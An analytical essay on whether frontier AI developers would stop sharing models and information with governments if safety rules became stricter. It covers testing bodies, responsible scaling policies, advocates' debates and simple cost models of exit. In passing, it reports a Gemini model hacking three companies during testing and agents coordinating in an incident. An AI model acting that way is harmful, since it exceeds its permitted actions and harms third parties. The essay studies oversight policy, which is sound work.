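# Whether frontier AI developers would withdraw cooperation if safety demands were stricter

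## What developers give governments, and what withdrawing it would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (which also owns Facebook) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) notes that most frontier work happens in the United States. Governments depend on these firms for things they cannot easily get elsewhere, above all an early look at new models, and the firms provide much of this voluntarily. Some advocates of AI safety rules conclude that the firms may stop if governments ask for too much.

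Cooperation here means whatever a developer gives a government beyond what the law compels. Some of it is information. A developer can report incidents and publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) mentions OpenAI's account of how autonomous agents coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Probably the most valuable form of cooperation is pre-deployment access, which lets a government body test a model before its public release. Developers also sign codes of conduct and sometimes delay a release while officials examine the model.

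Developers also give governments political support. In 2023 OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2026 Anthropic circulated its own draft federal AI bill among lawmakers. However, backing a mild rule can be a way to head off a harsher one. Hashim (2026) made roughly that charge in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that the draft was much weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, and could forestall stronger regulation later.

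Because cooperation is defined as what a firm does "beyond what the law already compels", it shrinks by definition when a law makes a voluntary practice compulsory, even though the government loses nothing. A firm that publishes a safety framework voluntarily is cooperating, but once a law requires publication, as California's SB 53 does, publishing the same document counts only as compliance.

### Who receives it

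The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office, evaluates AI models, mainly for national security risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and works with developers on their safeguards. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that bind providers of general-purpose models.

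In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which a government can't get by buying a subscription. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it alone shows how well the model refuses but much less about what it could do.

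The centre is fragile. The Associated Press reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

If a developer stopped sharing models with CAISI, the centre would have little recourse, because Congress has not made pre-deployment testing compulsory. The British institute is in much the same position. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but declined to rule out legislation.

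The EU AI Office can compel providers to cooperate, under enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information or access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office starts with talks, however, and reserves these powers for cases where talks are not enough. A firm that stopped answering the office's questions would therefore soon face a formal demand for the same answers, whereas testers in London or Washington might have to go without them.

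### A ladder of strictness

Strictness is how much a demand costs or constrains a developer. Demands on frontier developers rise in roughly five steps:

1. Disclosure: the developer has to publish something. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require public safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. The cost is some staff time, plus the risk that others will hold the firm to its words.
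2. Required testing: the developer has to look for dangers and act on what it finds. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of harm on a large scale. This can add work before a launch and force changes to the product.
3. Outside audit: someone else checks. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House, and they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. The firm gives up the comfort of marking its own work.
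4. Government power to block a release: the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A firm could pay for a whole training run and then be unable to sell the result.
5. Limits on training: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would let CAISI make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to bounds on what goes into developing a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research. It would constrain the next model before it exists.

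The order is only approximate. A licence that a regulator always grants within a week could burden a firm less than compulsory testing that lasts two months. The EU AI Office can already ask a provider to pull a model from the market, so the upper steps are not purely hypothetical. But limits on training exist only in a draft, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

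How strict a demand is and whether the firm has to obey it are separate questions. The White House accord is on the third step but is voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A disclosure law is binding, even though it is only on the first step. Signing the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is optional and gives providers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Act's duties apply to them whether or not they sign.

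A firm's response to a voluntary commitment is limited evidence of how it would respond to a law. A firm may accept an audit pledge partly because it can abandon the pledge later with few consequences, so it might still resist a statute requiring the same audit. Refusing a voluntary commitment also has few consequences, and a firm that refuses one may still obey a law with the same content.

Calling this cooperation "voluntary" can be misleading. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, developers already wait for something close to permission without a licensing statute, and the bill would change the legal basis for this practice more than the practice itself.

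### Six forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal means that a developer ends or reduces its cooperation, or its presence in a market, in response to a demand. It can take six forms, and a government loses much more from some than from others.

| Form | What the developer does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a jurisdiction | Stops offering its AI products in a place | Business and cooperation elsewhere |
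| Holding back a product | Keeps one model or feature out of a place | Its other products there, and the duties attached to them |
| Refusing to sign | Declines a voluntary code or pledge | Sales, legal duties, other contact with officials |
| Cutting access or information | Stops letting officials test models, or tells them less | Sales and signatures |
| Fighting a rule | Lobbies against it or sues | Access, information, compliance |
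| Weakening its own commitments | Rewrites its safety framework to promise less | Access and signatures |

Leaving a jurisdiction is the most drastic form of withdrawal, and people often confuse it with moving a headquarters. Many technology laws use market-based jurisdiction, which means they apply to any firm that sells in a place, wherever its offices are. The EU's AI rules, for example, cover any company whose AI systems people use in the EU, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. A developer that closed its Dublin office but kept selling subscriptions in Ireland would still have the same duties. To escape them, it would have to give up its EU customers. An exit threat is a firm's statement that it will or may leave a jurisdiction if a rule passes. Such a threat is not yet a withdrawal, and it is worth checking exactly what the firm says it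 will move.

Holding back a product can look exactly like cooperation from outside. Suppose a model reaches Americans in March and Europeans in June. If the developer used those three months to let European officials test the model, it gave them something. If it kept the model out because it objected to a European rule, it took something away. The release dates are identical in the two cases, so one has to know why the firm waited. (It may also have been short of computing power, which is neither.)

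A refusal to sign is easy to see, but its importance is easy to overestimate. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Meta declined the Code of Practice while Google and OpenAI agreed to it. Meta remained subject to the Act despite refusing.

Cuts in access are much harder to see. In January 2026 the British government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the AI Security Institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A firm could therefore reduce access considerably before anyone outside noticed, so the absence of reported cuts is weak evidence that there were none.

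A developer may cut a government body's access to its models for reasons unrelated to that body's demands. In September 2026 the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It had asked developers not to share the models with the British before release, but it had reversed that request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A developer that complied would have cut Britain's access to satisfy Washington rather than in response to any British demand.

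A firm can weaken its commitments by editing its own framework, without needing permission or having to refuse an official directly. The edit counts as withdrawal only if a government's demand prompted it. Firms may also promise less for other reasons, such as competition from a rival that has promised nothing, and the revised text often won't show which reason applied.

### Opposing a rule while cooperating

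Fighting a rule is the form of withdrawal that causes the most confusion, because it is public but may leave other cooperation unchanged. For example, Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department's demands to loosen its safeguards on military use of its models, Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic's testing partnership with CAISI continued under updated terms in the same period. So a firm can be in court with one part of a government while another part tests its models. The case is limited as evidence because the Pentagon wanted weaker safeguards, while a strict safety rule would require stronger ones.

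A developer that opposes a bill reduces its cooperation only by withdrawing political support, and only if it gave that support before. If OpenAI now lobbied against a licensing bill, it would be withdrawing support for licensing that it offered in 2023, while a developer that never favoured licensing would be withdrawing nothing. Opposing the bill would not reduce CAISI's access to models for testing in either case.

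A firm that lobbies against a law and then complies with it in full is harder to classify. Suppose a firm voluntarily publishes a safety framework and gives CAISI early access to its models. A legislature then proposes to make frameworks compulsory. The firm lobbies against the bill, loses, and publishes everything the new law requires. Publishing the framework now counts as compliance instead of cooperation, as in the California example, but officials still receive it. If the firm also keeps up its early access, it has withdrawn only political support, if it ever gave any. It belongs under "fighting a rule" during the campaign and no longer fits any category once the campaign ends.

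A firm that obeyed the letter of the law but quietly stopped giving CAISI its models would still be cutting access, and perfect legal compliance would not make up for that. Cautious advocates have most reason to fear this outcome. It would not appear in a compliance record, so one would have to look for it separately.

The lobbying may also have partly worked. If legislators dropped an audit requirement before the vote to reduce the firm's opposition, its full compliance is evidence of how it responds to disclosure rules, but not of how it would have responded to an audit.

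## The argument for asking only what developers will accept

The case for modest demands starts from governments' dependence on the firms they want to regulate. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Governments need things that only developers can supply, such as early access to new models.
2. Developers can withhold these things at a cost they can bear.
3. They would do so if demands became moderately stricter than today's.
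4. The loss would outweigh what governments gained from the stricter terms.

The conclusion that advocates should ask only for what developers will accept depends on all four premises. If developers could withhold access but wouldn't, for instance, advocates would have no reason to limit their demands.

The strong version of the prediction that developers would withdraw is that any stricter demand ends cooperation. The weak version is that each increase in strictness reduces goodwill somewhat, so a developer might give testers one week with a new model instead of four. The conclusion that demands should be limited to what developers will accept follows directly only from the strong version. If goodwill declines gradually, a government can still make some demands that developers dislike, and advocates have to decide which ones are worth the lost goodwill.

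### Who makes the argument

People rarely state all four premises together. The blogger Scott Alexander came close in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post in which he asked why people who feared AI did not oppose AI companies the way environmentalists oppose oil companies. He answered that the companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models, and that if the safety movement declared war, "maybe we lose all these things". He also expected a shaming campaign to do the most harm to the companies most capable of shame, allowing firms that cared less to take the lead.

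Alexander was worried about safety researchers' access to models, though, not governments' access. He was also describing open hostility, which goes well beyond a moderately stricter rule. In the same essay he suggested that the biggest companies would be delighted by rules that let only them work on human-level AI, even if they had to do it very slowly. So he did not think strict rules always reduce cooperation.

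The fullest debate came in 2023, over responsible scaling policies, the first safety frameworks. Such a policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would be too dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, presented them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) as a first step that concerned companies could take themselves. Critics saw this as asking companies only for what they would volunteer. But METR said in the same document that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and the policies' best-known defenders also wanted binding law.

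Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We’re Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He thought too few people shared his fears to build a coalition for that. Responsible scaling policies were a compromise that people with other views could support, and he wanted regulation that "should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves". (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.)

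Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a similar position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that he had mostly argued for voluntary policies when the likely alternative was less action, and that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He also wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses, such as requiring better protections before a developer trains a larger model.

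Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, set out the most detailed sequence in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), in which companies would commit first and governments would then make the commitments compulsory and ideally stronger. In support of this order, he argued that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and that companies give up future value more readily than present value. He also argued that early successes would bring advocates more influence, and that governments find it easy to act when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the rest is proceeding without it.

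In these essays, none of the three predicted that developers would punish a government for asking for more. They thought the obstacle was political, in that too few people agreed about the danger. They came closest to predicting withdrawal when they discussed much stricter measures. Karnofsky worried that many researchers would go elsewhere if only some countries paused, and Christiano worried that a pause in the West alone would drive development into "laxer jurisdictions". In early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's essay made a plainer prediction. The commenter thought the EU had little leverage over technology companies, and that parts of its AI Act might prove so unreasonable that firms would have to ignore them or leave the market.

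Karnofsky later moved to Anthropic, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the clearest statement of the weak version. He wanted "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He thought burdensome measures with modest benefits would divert safety staff from more important work, tempt people to meet the letter of a requirement but not its spirit, and provoke a backlash against safety in general. He was writing mainly about companies' own policies, in defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally. But he also thought it was much easier for laws to require what developers already do. Even so, he agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies".

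Under his formula, advocates should avoid only demands whose pain is large compared with the risk they remove, so a very painful rule could pass if it prevented enough harm.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that many safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He wrote that these "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He attributed this to a lack of political will and uncertainty about what AI would do, but thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. Anthropic had earlier asked for a "light-touch" transparency requirement in its response to a California working group on AI. A developer that says only mild rules are feasible would itself be bound by stricter ones, so its judgment deserves somewhat less weight.

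Officials who defend voluntary testing do not necessarily accept this argument. Narayan, the British AI minister, may have defended voluntary testing because he feared losing access to models or because he thought the system was working. His refusal to rule out legislation would be odd if he believed the strong version of the argument.

### Whether advocates bargain against themselves

Critics reply that advocates who ask only for what companies will accept give up stricter demands before the companies have to oppose them. Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, made this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong* (2023). Given the companies' record, he did not expect them to adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. He expected them to argue that pausing was unrealistic and press governments to make a weak version law instead. He thought policymakers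 would struggle to tell weak policies from ambitious ones because the differences lay in details that nobody had quantified. He proposed calling the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and publishing next to them the measures that would be sufficient.

A commenter replied to Campos that passing a weak rule now makes a stronger one easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic impact will keep creating chances to legislate. The two disagree largely about how quickly rules can be strengthened. Campos doubted that anyone could name an industry whose safety regime had improved greatly within five years. Aviation's had improved that much, but over decades and after many crashes.

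The record so far gives both sides some support, because voluntary steps have become law, but the laws are mild. Karnofsky said in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation that had passed or nearly passed required developers to have something like a responsible scaling policy. He did not think legislators had come close to requiring pauses or specific, ambitious protections. The stricter bills that members of Congress introduced later in 2026 were still proposals in December.

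Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) were harsher, accusing safety advocates of lying. They had met many people who believed that work towards human-level AI should stop but who publicly backed only what seemed feasible. They argued that each person who did this made the belief look rarer than it was and made it harder to state openly. In their view, advocates who felt trapped by the Overton window (the range of policies that people treat as respectable) were therefore helping to keep it in place.

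In the best reply to the charge of lying, a commenter on their essay argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. Christiano replied that he had often said slower development would be safer, while adding that it would be costly and politically difficult without clearer evidence of risk. These replies address the accusation of dishonesty but are weaker against the strategic objection, because a legislator who hears only about $15 will not learn how many people want $20.

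Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the same criticism of SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Legislators passed it and the governor vetoed it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares recalled advising that the bill should speak openly of extinction and have real force. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have become law, but Soares concluded that politicians had never understood what it was for. He argued that a request for annual reports would look "fishy" coming from people who really expected AI to kill everyone.

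Soares admitted that the episode fitted both interpretations. A tougher bill would have given its opponents more to attack, and it is hard to name who would have switched sides to support it. He later offered newer evidence: five of the seven national security professionals he approached strongly praised his blunt book on AI extinction. This shows that serious people will listen to the message, but praising a book is much easier than voting for a burdensome law. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately had agreed to do so in public. One member, Brad Sherman, later consulted Soares on a bill, but it was called the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, and Sherman's office described any future pause as unlikely.

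ControlAI, a campaign group, has tested blunt messaging on a larger scale. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour reported that experts had warned the group that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. In a little over a year, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, and found little sign that those he looked up had made the issue a priority. Another commenter said that signing a vague statement is different from passing a law that stops people from making a lot of money.

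Opinion polls are consistent with ControlAI's result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. The website Transformer has argued that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people".

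All this evidence concerns politicians and the public. It weakens the claim that nobody will listen to stricter proposals, which was the main reason Karnofsky and Amodei gave for asking for less, but it shows very little about whether developers would stop sharing their models. Public support could still affect developers indirectly, since a firm that refuses a popular demand risks losing customers and prompting a harsher law.

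### What governments could get without goodwill

The first premise is true in one sense, because developers own the models and most of the records. But the argument needs the stronger claim that governments depend on developers' consent. Governments could get many of the things they want by using a legal power or another source instead.

| What a government wants | How it could get it without goodwill | What it might still lack |
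|---|---|---|
| Records of tests and incidents | Subpoena, or a reporting law | Tests that nobody ran, and incidents that nobody outside suspects |
| Facts that a firm is hiding | Whistleblowers | Regular coverage, since someone has to come forward |
| Knowledge of how a released model behaves | Ordinary customer access | Any warning before release, and a view of what the safeguards hide |
| An unreleased model, or one without safeguards | A law that compels access | Help from the engineers who know the model best |
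| Assurance about security and training | Inspection | Staff who can interpret what they find |
| A delayed release | Power to block it | Extra caution in cases the law did not foresee |
| Signatures and political support | No substitute | Little that it needs, if it can pass laws without them |

Subpoenas work best when officials already know roughly what to ask for. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing. Officials would have had trouble demanding records of the hacks before anyone outside Google suspected them. The victims might have noticed a break-in without connecting it to an AI model. A standing duty to report serious incidents, with penalties for not doing so, would partly solve this problem, although a firm could still fail to notice an incident or understate its severity.

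A stricter law can also give the government more information than it had under voluntary cooperation, because it can require developers to produce records they otherwise would not. In its response to the California working group, Anthropic pointed out that developers had no duty to document their tests publicly, and so not all of them did.

Testing released models is a poor substitute for pre-deployment access because it comes too late and is often less reliable. Hubinger defines a capabilities evaluation as a test of whether a model could do something if it were trying to. He thinks such tests can be reliable, but only with careful engineering and fine-tuning, which means training the model further. A tester who can only type questions into a public product usually can't fine-tune the model. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a government can fine-tune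 it without asking anyone, but by then the model is available to everyone else too.

Access compelled by law would not include the help that people give only voluntarily. A developer forced to comply could hand over a model with little documentation and answer each question literally. How much this matters depends on what the government's own staff could work out without that help. The US testing centre has a small budget, so it would probably have more difficulty than its British counterpart with a developer that did only what the law required.

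Strict rules can also make developers' assessments of their own models less reliable. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would have had to slow down or pause if it had found that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked those capabilities, although he did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. A law that relied on firms' own findings would create the same pressure. Independent testing would reduce it, so a government that attaches heavy consequences to a dangerous result has good reason to also require developers to give independent testers access to their models.

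Governments depend on developers' consent mainly where they lack legal powers, as in the United States and Britain. A stricter law could end most of that dependence, but governments would still need developers' cooperation until it took effect. If a developer stopped sharing models when a legislature began to debate compulsory testing, officials could lose access to new models for months, and the bill might then fail.

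### Whether the loss would outweigh the gain

Proposing a stricter rule is worthwhile, roughly, if the expected gain, *q* × *G*, is greater than the expected loss, *p* × *L*. Here *G* is the gain if the rule passes, and *q* is the chance that it passes. *L* is the value of the cooperation that developers would withdraw and that the law could not replace, and *p* is the chance that they withdraw it because of the proposal.

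Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain is 8 and the rule has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected gain is 4. If all existing cooperation is worth 10 and is certain to end, as on the strong version, the proposal does more harm than good. If developers would instead withdraw only a tenth of it, as the weak version might suggest, the loss is 1 and the proposal is clearly worth making. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of passing falls below about 12%. Caution therefore makes most sense for proposals that would anger developers and have almost no chance of becoming law. (The calculation leaves out the critics' point that a mild request also has a cost, because it can make stricter ones look extreme.)

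How much governments would lose depends on what cooperation gives them now, and some of it gives them little. One participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions". In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS compared the same policy with British government guidance and asked for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify. Karnofsky himself does not believe such a policy will lead any frontier company to slow down significantly unilaterally. He expects a company with little interest in safety to abandon its commitment once it becomes burdensome. If he is right, this form of cooperation becomes less reliable as models become more dangerous.

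Other forms of cooperation are worth more. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak (trick into evading their safeguards) for help with chemical and biological weapons. He thinks the company would not have protected its models as well without something like the policy, because many busy teams had to agree on a goal. Early access to models with their safeguards removed is probably even more valuable.

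The size of the gain depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. In 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at above 10% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon. Christiano thought that very good responsible scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold but still leave a lot of it. On estimates like these, a strict rule that removed even a small part of the remaining danger could be worth more than several years of voluntary testing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely will see a small gain and may reasonably prefer to keep the testers' access. The people most worried about AI will therefore find the fourth premise hardest to defend, unless they think strict rules would fail or make things worse.

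One argument for asking only what developers will accept is based on competition. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Alexander's worry that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would develop advanced AI first. Anthropic gave a similar reason for giving up its pause commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This is a good objection to asking one careful firm to slow down alone, but a much weaker objection to a rule that binds its rivals equally. Campos suggested that companies could make a similar arrangement privately, with each promising to adopt strict measures if all the other large ones did. But a national rule binds only the firms within its reach, and Alexander regarded China as the biggest problem with regulating AI heavily in the United States.

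Two rules of similar strictness can also differ greatly in how much they need developers' help. A compulsory testing law gives the government access to models even if developers would not volunteer it. A training limit with no inspections would depend on developers to report honestly what they were training, so a government could lose their goodwill and gain very little. Karnofsky drew a comparable distinction between two possible pauses. He would probably have welcomed a US law against larger training runs if the public broadly supported it, even with fairly weak enforcement at first. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

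### What would count as evidence of withdrawal

The remaining premises, that developers can afford to withdraw and that they would, are claims about behaviour, so they can be tested against the record. Cases where a developer refused without losing customers, government contracts or investment would support the claim that it can afford to withdraw. A quick reversal after losing business would be evidence against that claim.

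The best evidence that strictness causes withdrawal would be a developer cutting testers' access soon after a government made a stricter demand and restoring it when the government relented, while rivals that did not face the demand carried on as before. The developer's own explanation would also help, especially if given in advance. A threat to withdraw is much weaker evidence, because a developer that intends to keep cooperating can still gain from making one.

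The argument would be weaker if a developer came under a stricter rule it had opposed and kept giving officials more than the rule required. Compliance alone would not count as evidence against it. One clear case of continued cooperation would refute the strong version of the argument, which is that any stricter demand would make developers withdraw cooperation.

The weak version is harder to test because almost any loss of enthusiasm seems to fit it. But it does predict that, other things being equal, stricter demands will reduce cooperation more. If developers withdraw about as much cooperation after a disclosure rule as after compulsory testing, something other than strictness is probably the cause.

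That pattern is hard to see because few strict demands ever reach developers. Governments often soften a demand until developers accept it.

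## When refusing or leaving would pay a developer

A developer that faces a stricter rule can comply, leave the market, or stay and refuse. If it cared only about money, it would choose the most profitable option. Executives also care about principle, pride and their standing with officials, so profit alone doesn't determine what a firm will do, but comparing the profit from each option shows which threats the firm could carry out without hurting itself financially.

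### The participation condition

The participation condition is the condition under which complying is worth more to a firm than refusing or leaving. As far as leaving is concerned, a firm does better to stay in a market if

profit there > fixed costs of complying + costs that grow with sales + cost of delay.

Some costs, such as a compliance team, stay the same however much the firm sells. Others, such as checking how each business customer uses a model, rise with sales. Delay also costs money because a model released later earns less.

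"Profit" here means revenue from a market minus the costs the firm would avoid by leaving it. Most of the cost of training a model isn't subtracted, because the firm would train it for its other customers anyway. A developer that loses money overall can therefore still lose more by leaving Europe.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer makes a profit of $1.5 billion a year on sales of $4 billion in one market. A new rule costs it $50 million plus 2% of sales ($80 million), for a total of $130 million, and delays its releases by two months. If each month of delay costs a month's profit ($125 million), the delay costs $250 million and the whole rule costs $380 million. The developer still makes $1.12 billion, so it stays. Leaving would be the better choice only if the delay reached about 11 months.

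A month's profit roughly estimates what a month's delay would cost a developer. The estimate is too high if customers keep paying for the older model while they wait, and too low if they switch permanently to a rival.

Fixed costs matter most in small markets. If the same developer made only $40 million a year in some country, a separate $50 million compliance programme would be enough to drive it out. Developers should therefore be more likely to leave small countries with unusual rules than to leave the EU. They should also be more likely to leave before paying the fixed cost than afterwards, when leaving wouldn't recover the money.

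A developer that stays in the market but refuses to comply faces a different cost, which depends on enforcement. Suppose it has worldwide sales of $36 billion and can be fined up to 3% of that, the ceiling in the EU's AI Act. The largest fine would be $1.08 billion, so spending $380 million to comply is cheaper if the chance of that fine is above about 35%. A firm that expects weak enforcement might ignore a rule that would not have made it leave. If regulators can also pull a model from the market, refusing has a higher expected cost, because the firm could lose its sales there too.

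### Rules that delay training

Suppose instead that anyone who sells in the market needs permission before training a larger model, and that permission takes two months. The developer's new models come out two months late everywhere. If the developer makes another $12 billion a year elsewhere, the same delay costs it nine times as much.

| Invented example | Rule on sale | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|
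| Fixed costs and share of sales | $130 million | $130 million |
| Two months' delay | $250 million | $2,250 million |
| Total cost of complying | $380 million | $2,380 million |
| Profit lost by leaving | $1,500 million | $1,500 million |
| Delay at which leaving pays | About 11 months | About 5 weeks |

Leaving would cost the developer $1.5 billion but save it about $2.4 billion. It is therefore much more plausible that firms would withdraw over limits on training than over conditions on sale, even if the delay is the same.

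The result depends on the developer being unable to separate this market from the rest of its business. If it could train and release models freely elsewhere, and needed permission only for those it brought into this market, the delay would cost it only local profit. It would then do better to release late in this market than to leave it.

Whether leaving pays also depends on whether it frees the developer from the rule. If the developer trains its models in the country that made the rule, the government can regulate the training wherever the customers are. A developer that stopped selling there would lose $1.5 billion, and a two-month delay would still cost it $2 billion on its other business, so it would do better to stay.

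A larger market also raises the delay at which leaving pays. If the developer made $7.5 billion of its $13.5 billion there, and its sales were larger in proportion, the delay would have to reach about six months. For an American developer, the United States is probably closer to this case than to the one in the table.

### What a firm would have to move

A law with market-based jurisdiction applies to any developer that sells in a territory, so a developer can escape it only by giving up its customers there. If a law covers only training done in the territory, a developer can move the training and keep the customers. If a law covers both, a developer has to move its training and give up its sales to escape it.

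Moving the training of frontier models to another country would be slow. A firm can copy a model's weights abroad quickly, but large data centres take years to plan and build, and they need a lot of electricity. Researchers would have to move too, and any who preferred to stay could join a rival nearby, because California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements.

An American developer would also need its government to tolerate the move. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, and it could refuse export licences to a firm that was moving to avoid its laws. The firm might also lose government contracts. And the new host country could adopt similar rules once the data centres were built, when moving again would be expensive.

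A dispute with a home government may lead to repeated bargaining. During one such dispute in June 2026, the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He didn't expect the company to leave, though this was only one analyst's guess.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) traces the link between movable wealth and political power back several centuries. He quotes the English writer James Harrington, who compared riches to hawks, with those in land tied to the perch and those in money "the swiftest of flight". Montesquieu later welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because it let merchants move wealth out of a ruler's reach and so discouraged arbitrary rule. A frontier developer's weights and code can move like money,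 while its data centres are more like land. A government that regulates training where it happens is therefore regulating the assets that are harder to move.

Governments can also change how easy it is to leave. *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, calls the ability to shape firms' exit options "structuring power" and argues that regulators and businesses both have it to varying degrees. A government can use this power by extending its law to everyone who sells in its market, or by persuading other countries to adopt the same rule. In the invented example, the developer's $12 billion of business elsewhere gives it a reason to leave only while the rule doesn't apply there.

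### What firms accept to avoid a law

Much of what governments get from developers is voluntary, so it also matters what a firm will agree to while a law is only a possibility. Economists have studied this question for pollution. In the model of Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, a regulator and a polluter negotiate, and the polluter knows that a law may follow if they fail. It will sign only if the agreement costs it no more than it expects to lose otherwise:

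cost of voluntary terms ≤ chance of a law × cost of that law.

With a 30% chance of the $380 million rule, the developer would therefore accept voluntary terms costing up to $114 million. If advocates stopped pressing for the law and its chance fell to 5%, the limit would fall to $19 million. In this model, a credible prospect of strict law increases voluntary cooperation, contrary to the argument for modest demands.

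Threatening a stricter bill doesn't always help advocates, because it also gives firms more reason to lobby. To avoid a 30% chance of a rule costing $600 million, a developer would accept terms costing up to $180 million. If lobbying halved the chance to 15%, the developer would accept terms costing only up to $90 million, less than under the milder bill. The option to leave also limits how much a developer can lose. Leaving would cost it $1.5 billion, so even a $2.4 billion rule would count as a $1.5 billion loss in this calculation.

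*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives a good reason for governments to compromise. In its model, each further cut in pollution costs more than the last. If safety measures work the same way, measures that cost 30% as much as the full law would be more than 30% as strict. They would be about 55% as strict if, for example, costs rise with the square of strictness. A government might reasonably prefer a guaranteed agreement at that level to a 30% chance of the full law.

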